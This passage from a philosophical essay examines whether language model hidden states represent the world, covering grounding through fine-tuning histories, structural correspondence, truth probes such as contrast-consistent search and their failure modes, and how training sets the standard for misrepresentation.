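Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that hidden states themselves can be about the world if they meet two conditions. First, a state must carry information about something, possibly through a long chain of other people's reports, as most people's thoughts about enriched uranium do. Second, learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information, which means the state can fail to perform its function.

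The second condition is harder for a language model to meet. Its immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds does not depend on what the world is like. But developers usually then fine-tune the model with human feedback. People rank the model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict these rankings, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise the predicted score. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that, because the truth of the answers affected the rankings, the model acquires the further function of producing true statements. A state that leads it to produce false statements can then misrepresent the world.

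The river and office models have only learned to predict text, so on this account their states probably aren't about rivers or staff. The states could come to be about them if people fine-tuned one model for truth about rivers and the other for truth about the office, even if the rankings matched and the two models still had identical weights. If somebody then changed only the river model's printed vocabulary, so that token 1 appeared as "Asha", the model's history would still connect its states to rivers.

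Training a model on pictures and sounds would not remove the need for a suitable history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have much more information about the world than a text model, but its task would still be to predict recordings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière later wrote a Brains Blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In a reply to it, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until the controllers' internal states guide successful behaviour. A human judges the success in that case too. The objection shows how undemanding the two conditions are, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not trying to show that a model understands anything or has a mind. They add in the post that a model's contents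 may be "alien", tracking features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept. If so, a probe for a human concept could at best find something close to that concept.

### Correspondences that a model uses

Williams considers whether hidden states could represent the world as a map does, by sharing its structure. Language models' states for colour words, for example, are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. But such matches are easy to find, and these states may match only the patterns in which people use colour words, which may in turn match the colours. Williams therefore requires that the model *exploit* the match with the world, which means that later processing responds to the relations among the states and that the model's success depends on how well those relations match the world.

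Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provide some evidence for the first part. They found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to a hidden state. When they added the same vector in other runs, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", although 37% of these interventions had no effect. To test the second part, Williams proposes adjusting the hidden states to match the real relations between countries and capitals and, separately, to match the statistics of which words occur together. These can differ, because writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. The adjustment that improves performance more should show which structure the model relies on.

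Chen and colleagues ran part of this test in 2023. They pushed the states for cities away from the correct latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming each city's country, but they didn't compare this with a change to the word statistics. They also scored the models on geographical facts, although the models had learned only to predict text.

Other evidence suggests that learning to predict data can make a model track the data's source. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols produced by a process that moves at random between unseen states. The transformers learned to encode how probable each unseen state was, including information they didn't need to predict the next symbol. A model trained on ordinary text may similarly track what produced it, but the immediate source of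 a text is its writer, who may be wrong about the world.

Even Williams's full test could not determine whether the states in the invented case are about rivers or the office. If the two had identical structures, any adjustment that improved the match with one would equally improve the match with the other. Williams would have to rely on the models' training histories, which he also uses to decide what counts as success.

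### Representation without a verdict on content

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether language models represent anything at all, leaving aside what they represent. Yetman argues that some of their behaviour depends on representations, against the view that a model works like a look-up table, recombining memorized text. The paper proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to be a representation: it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

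Robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who always lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. Yetman's conditions therefore don't provide a standard of success. They also seem to allow a state to have several contents at once, since a state that carries information about the word "Severn" may also carry information about the river. This is consistent with Yetman's neutrality, but it means a model could have representations without our knowing when any of them is mistaken.

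In his work on *propositional interpretability*, David Chalmers proposes that researchers go beyond what a state is about and try to find out which propositions an AI system treats as true, probable or desirable, logging these attitudes over time. As Millière and Buckner explain, he means "generalized" attitudes, which need not share all the features of human belief and desire. Researchers could then study something like a model's beliefs without first deciding whether it has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein have raised the difficulty that a model's answers may change with the wording of a prompt, so it may have no stable attitude to log. Researchers would also need a way to assign contents to states, and the theories above disagree about how to do that.

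### What a truth probe reads

A truth probe is a simple attempt to detect one such attitude. Researchers train it on a model's hidden states for true and false statements. But true statements also tend to be ones that people often make and that a rater would approve of, so a probe that separates the two sets might be detecting any of these properties.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, a method that needs no labels for truth. They turn each question into two texts, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The probe assigns a probability of truth to each, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no", and training minimizes

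(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The hope is that a probe that keeps both terms small will have found truth, because exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other properties satisfy the same objective. For example, a probe satisfies it by assigning 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question mentions a river, and doing the reverse for every other question.

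| Question | Truth probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | River probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Loss for each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Avon join the Severn? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Does the Rhine flow into the Black Sea? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Both probes are perfect by this measure, and the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues also found the problem in practice. When they added a random word to each text, or the opinion of a character called Alice, the method often found a probe for the added word or for Alice's opinion.

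Probes trained with labels can fail too. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of their training statements, and the probes did worse than chance. The probes may have learned to recognize something like a simple affirmative sentence from an encyclopedia. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore requires that a probe also work with new phrasing and new subjects, and that it avoid classifying statements that are neither true nor false.

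A probe could pass these tests and still track common opinion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found evidence that consistent truth directions exist only in more capable models, but it warns that probes are likely to capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, because models learn mainly by imitating what people write.

Experiments in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separate some of these possibilities. They compare falsehoods that people of a past era believed with other falsehoods from the same era. A probe could tell the two kinds apart, but its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. This suggests the truth probe isn't just tracking whether people once believed a statement. It might still track whether people assert the statement today, and the paper acknowledges that it may track coherence or likelihood.

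*Social Priors* (2026) tests a truth direction on models that had learned conflicting accounts of the world. The researchers found the direction in the language model Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations along with their negations, and then kept it fixed. It still separated ordinary truths from falsehoods in all 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with scores of 0.94 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers then negated the claims from the conflicting accounts. If the direction tracks what a version has learned to accept, negation should lower the reading for claims from that version's own account and raise it for claims from the other three. This happened in all 12 cases they could test.

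Since the worlds conflict, the direction can't track truth in every version. A better description is that it tracks what each version has learned to treat as true. But each version learned about its world from texts, so the results also fit a direction that tracks what the training texts assert.

Neither comparison settles whether a truth probe detects likely approval rather than truth. Researchers could test this with statements that are true but unwelcome, such as fair criticism of a user's poem, and others that are false but flattering. They would also need an intervention to show that the model uses what the probe detects.

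### One state, different verdicts

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" because most writers in its training data made this mistake. Whether the hidden state behind the answer is accurate depends on which capacity we are explaining.

| Capacity | What the state has to get right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What writers usually put next | Accurate |
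| Answering truthfully | Which city is the capital | Mistaken |
| Winning raters' approval | What raters will accept | Accurate if they share the misconception |

Williams describes a similar case, in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" gives the most likely continuation of the text, but its answer is false.

Harding's test for misrepresentation doesn't remove this dependence, because it checks whether correcting a state improves the output, which depends on the model's task. If we change the state behind "Sydney" so that the model says "Canberra", its answer becomes true but its prediction of the text becomes worse. The test would therefore find a mistake if the task is answering questions, but not if it is predicting text. Millière and Buckner accordingly treat the test as one we can apply only after a theory has supplied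 a standard of correctness. A researcher who reports that a model's state is mistaken therefore has to say what the model is supposed to be doing.

We would expect this on Egan's account. The weights, the activations and their correlations with texts and cities are the same in every row of the table, and only the capacity changes.

### Whether training sets the standard

A realist can agree that error depends on a capacity but deny that the interpreter chooses the capacity. Williams adapts Shea's account, on which the standard for error comes from whatever stabilized the behaviour in the past. Training on prediction reinforces likely continuations whether or not they are true, while fine-tuning with human feedback discourages some answers *because* they are false. So the answer "Sydney" is a success for a model that has only learned to predict text and a failure for one fine-tuned to be truthful,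 regardless of what a theorist wants to explain.

This is a good answer to the claim that the standard depends on the theorist, but it doesn't show that the standard is truth. The weights change in response to a score that reflects raters' preferences, and a false answer can score highly if the raters believe it. Shea preferred "fly" to "small dark moving thing" because it explains the frog's survival without an extra premise. By the same reasoning, the standard would be approval rather than truth, because truth explains why a model's answers persisted only if we add that raters usually prefer true ones. The realist may then have to count "Sydney" as accurate whenever the raters shared the mistake.

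Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers instructed the raters to judge truthfulness, which helps fix the function. That would give the expected verdict on "Sydney", but the standard would then come partly from the developers' purposes. A theorist can still be wrong about those purposes, so this isn't the same as letting the interpreter decide. The case for a standard beyond approval is stronger where developers check answers automatically, for instance by running a program the model has written, because the score then doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

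A single model may also be subject to several standards. If a user asks for a speech by a character who is bad at geography, "Sydney" may be the right answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a prompt can set a temporary standard. Egan could include the training, the instructions and the prompt in her theory proper, and still say that we must decide which of them matters to our question. The choice is more constrained than it was for the frog, because developers and users can tell us what they want from the model.

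Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, considers a more demanding kind of representation, whose failures must count as failures within the system's own organization, not only in an outside observer's judgement. Raters, developers and users are all outside the network, so their judgements are not enough. A model might come closer to Wu's condition if a later process detected that "Sydney" was wrong and corrected it, and researchers could look for such a process by intervening on the hidden states. But a model that had learned the misconception thoroughly might have no process that detects the mistake, even though its answer would still be false.
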